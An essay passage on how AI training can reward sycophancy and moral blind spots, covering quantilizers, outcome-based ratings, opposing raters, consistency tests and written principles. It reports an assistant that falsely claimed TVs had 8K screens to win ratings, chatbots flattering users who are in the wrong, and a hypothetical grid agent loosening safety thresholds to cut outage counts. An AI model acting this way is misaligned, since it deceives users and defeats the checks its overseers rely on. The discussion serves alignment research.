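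All of this depends on the trusted distribution. *when to use quantilization* explains why people usually assume that a teacher may forget to penalize some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Moral blind spots break this assumption, because people make such mistakes often and don't notice them. About half the time, chatbots already side with users who are in the wrong, so a quantilizer built on their replies could do so every time even at q = 0.5. Quantilizers protect much better against strange plans that people would almost never carry out than against ordinary flattery.

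Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the limits on each step multiply together. If a system quantilizes each of three steps separately with q = 0.1, a particular three-step sequence could become up to a thousand times as likely.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simple simulated games, using recordings of people playing as the trusted distribution. In one, a one-legged robot should hop forward, but the score rewards leaning forward, and a pure optimizer leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the pure optimizer in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation of the recordings only in the hopping game, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey had expected quantilizers to do best in a pinball game, the only one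 where the guarantee applied, but they did not.

### Better-informed raters

People usually rate a chatbot's reply before they have seen the results of following it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that such early ratings reward the chatbot for raising people's expectations. They studied a shopping assistant helping a customer who needs a specific feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The assistant can see the features of three products, but the customer can't.

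The researchers trained one version of the assistant on ratings given right after the conversation. They trained the other on ratings given after the customer had decided what to buy and a language model had simulated the outcome. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed, so the assistant can't earn a higher rating by promising an 8K screen that the television lacks. Language models played the customers and raters during training.

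When an assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while customers' actual benefit fell. In one conversation, the assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Two hundred people then tried the two finished assistants and rated them almost equally right after the conversation (3.74 and 3.69 out of 5). Once people learned whether their purchase met their needs, ratings of the assistant trained on immediate ratings fell to 2.65, while ratings of the other stayed at 3.71. With the first assistant, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% with the second.

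These differences are large, but they concern errors of fact. The effect on a separate sycophancy benchmark was small. The original model scored 68.5%, immediate feedback raised this to 70.0%, and feedback after the outcome lowered it to 66.7%.

Seeing simulated consequences helps the man who kept his sister waiting only if he judges them well. A simulation might show her gradually calling less. He might then see that the flattering reply had served him badly, or he might take the fewer calls as more proof that she is unreasonable.

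Feedback after the outcome could also introduce its own error. People expect to regret losses caused by acting more than equal losses caused by doing nothing. In the study by Liang and colleagues, people who bought something learned whether it suited them. People who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not rate an assistant lower for talking them out of a good purchase. A chatbot trained this way on moral questions might learn to advise doing nothing because that advice is less likely to be rated poorly.

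A simpler change is to rank posts by what people say they want to see instead of what they click on. In the Twitter audit described earlier, a feed ranked by stated preference was less hostile than the engagement-ranked one, but almost all of the reduction was in attacks on the reader's own side. This is about what we should expect. People can say they don't want posts they find hard to stop reading, so stated preferences can correct for weak self-control. But if someone thinks attacks on the other side are fair, their stated preferences will reflect that judgment.

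### Raters who disagree

Another approach is to use raters with different interests. Suppose that in the blind-spot example the sister also scores each reply, her scores match the replies' true values, and the system selects the reply with the highest average of the two scores. Flattering replies score 3 on average with the man and −1 with her, so their combined score averages 1. With 100 candidates, the chance that a flattering reply wins falls from 49% to less than 1%. It keeps falling as the number of candidates grows, because a larger search finds better replies that both people like.

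This works because the second rater doesn't share the man's bias. If his best friend shares it, adding the friend's score, or the scores of a thousand similar friends, would change nothing. A developer can't usually consult the other person in a user's quarrel, but could hire raters to read each reply from that person's point of view. The method still misses errors that everyone shares, and it gives no weight to anyone the raters leave out.

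AI can also help raters. A language model might point out that a reply never considers the sister's side, or that it describes an act of spite as self-respect. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues found that model-written criticism helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries.

On moral questions, however, a rater may not be able to tell whether such criticism has revealed a real flaw or merely persuaded them that there is one. In the small experiment described earlier, people did not notice that a chatbot was trying to change their moral ratings. If a developer trains the helper on how useful raters find it, that training will push it to please them, just as it does the model it criticizes. As a precaution, developers can use the two-sided test described earlier, in which helpers argue for a reply to some raters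 and against it to others, and exclude from training any verdicts that simply follow the helper.

### Describing the same case twice

Comparing a chatbot's replies to two descriptions of the same conflict can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. A developer could give the chatbot the man's and his sister's accounts of their quarrel, as Naveed and Fain did with other conflicts, and discard replies that assure both of them that they did nothing wrong.

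Lee and colleagues used paired cases to measure omission bias. A model shows this bias if, for example, it declines to have a badly injured deer killed but also declines to stop someone else from killing it. The researchers then tried four prompts that might reduce the bias. The table gives average results for eight models.

| Instruction to the model | "No" to both (omission bias) | "Yes" to both (action bias) | Same outcome favored in both |
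|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle first | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Argue against a first answer | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Imagine the situation reversed | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Stating a principle first made omission bias less common, but about half of the reduction was a shift to action bias rather than to consistent judgment. A developer who measured only omission bias would therefore overestimate the benefit of stating a principle first, and would also overestimate the benefit of step-by-step reasoning.

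The averages also combine very different results from individual models. With the principle-first prompt, omission bias in Llama 3.1 70B fell from 11% to 1%, but action bias rose from 5% to 19%, so the model became less consistent overall. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, omission bias rose from 49% to 90%.

Lee and colleagues also examined the models' step-by-step reasoning about pairs to which the models had originally answered "no" twice. The models cited moral principles in 61% of the cases where they became consistent and in 62% of those where they switched to "yes" twice. Models can evidently mention a principle without applying it evenly.

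A consistent answer can also be wrong. A model that always sides with the older sibling would pass the test with both accounts of the quarrel. A check that misses some errors also becomes less useful as the search grows. Suppose a check catches 90% of the blind-spot replies in the worked example, and the ones it misses score as highly as the rest. With 1,000 candidates, the chance of selecting a harmful reply falls from 96% to about 33%. With 10,000 candidates, it rises back to about 83%, because the longer search finds more of the replies the check misses.

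### Errors that nobody has measured

Once developers can measure an error, they can look for ways to reduce it. Lee and colleagues needed a way to count inconsistent answers to tell which of their four prompts helped.

The same approach could work for any moral error that someone can turn into a test, because developers can then try ideas and keep the ones that improve the score. They can do this for sycophancy because people have already noticed it and written tests for it. The approach fails when developers share a moral error and regard it as good judgment, because no score will improve when a method corrects the error. Their tests may even penalize the correction.

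A test can also measure something narrower than its name suggests. A developer who worked only to improve scores on the early sycophancy tests could have left the man's flattering reply unchanged.

Even a good test covers only some cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an error can be small on tested examples and much larger on the behavior that optimization leads to. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages an energy grid and is supposed to prevent outages. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent could reduce the number of outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger them, which would risk a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues argue that designers can fix almost any failure once they know about it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

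### Written principles

A developer can write down how the system should behave and train it to follow that text, instead of rewarding whatever raters like. Sharma, McCain and colleagues report that developers now often train models on examples generated from written specifications or constitutions, though human feedback remains central. In one version, constitutional AI, a language model revises and compares replies according to a list of principles, and the developer trains a reward model on those comparisons.

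Written principles don't depend on a user's mood. In its Model Spec (2025), OpenAI tells its models that they exist to help users, not to flatter them or agree with them all the time. A rule like this is the same whether the chatbot is talking to the man or his sister. Outsiders can also read it and object to it, which they can't do with the judgments behind millions of ratings.

But people write the principles, and they have blind spots too. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first experiment, the order in which philosophers read dilemmas influenced the general principles they endorsed afterward. Thousands of raters may disagree with each other, but a small group of colleagues at one company may share an error, and the principles they write affect every conversation the system has. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026,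 where it wrote that it doesn't want Claude's ethics to be limited by the company's own mistakes or by those of its time and place. That aim is sensible, but it leaves open how anyone could tell whether Claude had corrected a mistake or made a new one.

A principle also needs interpretation. "Avoid causing harm" could lead a model to advise against any action that hurts someone, even when doing nothing would hurt more people. If another language model judges whether replies follow the principles, its biases also affect the training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models endorsed wrong claims slightly more often after training with judges told to value supportiveness, a quality many companies would include in their principles.

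Written principles replace one source of judgment with another. This helps most when the principles reflect what people think when they are calm. Many users who enjoy hearing that they were right in a quarrel would probably have agreed, a week before the quarrel, that a chatbot should tell them when they are wrong. But an error that people would have defended just as firmly a week earlier will probably remain in the principles.

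### Leaving the verdict to the user

A chatbot could avoid imposing anyone's principles by declining to make value judgments for people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues favor something close to this. They think each person must discover their own values, and they worry about an AI replacing a user's value judgments with its own, even when this is meant to help. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The person may know all the facts and think the forest matters, yet a chatbot might gradually persuade them that economic needs should come first. On this view, the person loses something even if the new opinion is better.

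Such a chatbot might ask the man what he thinks a fair response to his sister would have been. This could help if he believes spite is wrong but hasn't applied that belief to himself. If he answers that an hour's wait was fair, the question hasn't corrected his error, and his sister suffers for it. Neutrality is also hard to achieve because, as Cheng and colleagues note, people often take a neutral reply as approval.

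Some users also want a verdict. Sharma, McCain and colleagues accept that adults sometimes choose to defer to others, and that this isn't necessarily harmful. They suggest that users may rate conversations with more potential for disempowerment highly because they really do want to defer. Refusing to give a verdict to someone who asks for one overrides their wishes for the sake of their independence.

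### Is it paternalistic to overrule approval?

Nearly all these remedies let somebody else decide which of a user's approvals should count. The man is an adult, he knows his family better than any company does, and he liked the reply. Treating his opinion as a defect in the training data seems insulting. The people doing the correcting may also be wrong. If a few developers apply their moral views to hundreds of millions of conversations, their mistakes could do more damage than the scattered mistakes of users.

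One reply is that the man isn't the only person affected. Paternalism means interfering with someone for their own good, but a chatbot that won't help him justify spite is also protecting his sister. This reply applies to a lot of moral advice, since most moral questions involve how we treat other people, but not to choices that affect only the user, where the case for leaving people alone is strongest.

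Another reply is that a user's approval of a single answer may not reflect what they want overall. Some GPT-4o users complained about it, and a developer who had followed only the thumbs-up ratings would have ignored them. But some users may not want to be challenged. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let people choose among three chatbots, a slight majority picked the sycophantic one. Some of them may have wanted comfort and known that the chatbot's agreement didn't mean they were right.

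How intrusive the correction is also matters. If a chatbot tells the man his sister had reason to be angry and explains why, he is still free to argue, ignore it or ask someone else. If it steers him toward an apology by choosing which facts to mention, it takes away some of that freedom, even if he should apologize. The objection is therefore much stronger against hidden steering than against open disagreement. It is also stronger on questions where informed people disagree than on a case like his, which most strangers would judge the same way.

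Developers could also let users decide in advance how candid a chatbot should be. Anthropic's constitution sets a related standard, allowing users to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. The advantage of a setting is that the user chooses, whereas under Anthropic's standard the company or the model has to guess what the user would endorse. But the people who most need candor may be the least likely to turn it on, and the man's sister gets no say in his settings. A reasonable default would be for the chatbot to give him an honest opinion when he asks for one and remind him that it has heard only his side. He could choose gentler wording, as long as the opinion stayed honest.
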